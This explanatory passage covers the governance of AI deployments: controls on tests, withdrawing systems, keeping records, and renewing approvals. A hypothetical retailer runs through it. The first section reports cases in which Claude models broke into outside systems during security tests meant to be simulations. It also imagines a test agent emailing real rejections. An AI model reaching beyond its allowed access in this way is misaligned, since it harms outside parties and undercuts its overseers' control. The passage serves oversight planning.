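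### When a test reaches real systems

The early stages of an introduction limit harm only if the system cannot act outside the limits set for them. In the cases Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour reckless but found no attempt to conceal it.

An ordinary employer could make a similar mistake. Suppose the retailer tests an AI agent that drafts letters to unsuccessful candidates, but leaves the test copy connected to its live email system. The agent might then send rejections to employees whose applications nobody has considered yet.

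The retailer might not find out until one of them complained weeks later, which would suggest that nobody was checking the agent's actions closely during the test.

A test needs some of the same controls as a release. Before it starts, someone other than the test's designer should check what the system can reach, because a model that has been told it is in a simulation may still be able to reach real systems. During the test, someone has to watch what the system does and be able to disconnect it.

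After an incident of this kind, an organisation can disconnect all its tests from the internet and other live systems until it has checked them. This interrupts sound tests as well as faulty ones, but the organisation does not have to find every faulty test first. The drawback is that a model tested only offline may behave differently on the live internet. Using copies of real websites can reduce that difference, and the organisation could reconnect one kind of test at a time, after checking the controls on each.

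### Withdrawing a system

An organisation should plan how to withdraw a system before relying on it. If the retailer switches off its promotions tool, its stores will still have to choose supervisors. It therefore needs a fallback, such as the structured interview it rejected when it adopted the tool. Managers who have not held such interviews for three years may do them badly, but the retailer could keep them in practice by running one round of promotions a year without the tool. Waymo's fallback was simpler because its cars could often reach the same places by city streets, though more slowly.

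Switching off a system does not help the people it has already harmed, so the retailer would have to identify every promotion decision that involved the faulty version, reconsider those cases by the fallback process and tell the employees concerned. It would also have to remove or correct any scores that managers had copied into staff files or other software. Some decisions are hard to reverse. The retailer could hardly demote a supervisor who had done nothing wrong, but it could offer the person it passed over the next vacancy or compensation.

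All of this requires records of which version ranked whom, on what data, and what the manager then decided. A standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies that retire an AI system to preserve compliance records, including those from the retirement itself, and to decommission the system's computers securely, which involves wiping servers and storage. These two duties can conflict, because an investigator may need to rerun the old model to explain a decision. An agency should therefore archive the model and the necessary inputs before it wipes anything, and set a date for deleting personal data it no longer needs.

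Many systems stay in use because nobody has to decide whether to keep them. A deployment permit in California remains valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer surrenders it. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Guidance for Deployed AI Systems* instead advises agencies to reassess existing systems by asking, "If this system were proposed today, would you approve it?" They should start with systems that influence detention, sentencing or release, involve surveillance, or have led to complaints. If an agency would now generally avoid a system, it should look for alternatives, plan a transition where they exist, and not renew the contract without a review by its leadership. The agency records who made the decision, on what conditions, and when the next assessment is due.

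An expiry date goes further than a reassessment date, because the approval lapses unless somebody renews it. Renewal requires a comparison with the original evidence, which can reveal the effect of many small changes. The risks are that renewal becomes a formality, or that a useful system shuts down because somebody missed a deadline. The second risk could be limited if an expired approval ended only the new use and left earlier ones in place, as California's order did with Waymo's city service. The retailer might approve the promotions tool for one year at first, when it knows least about how the tool performs on its own staff, and for up to three years after that if the results hold.
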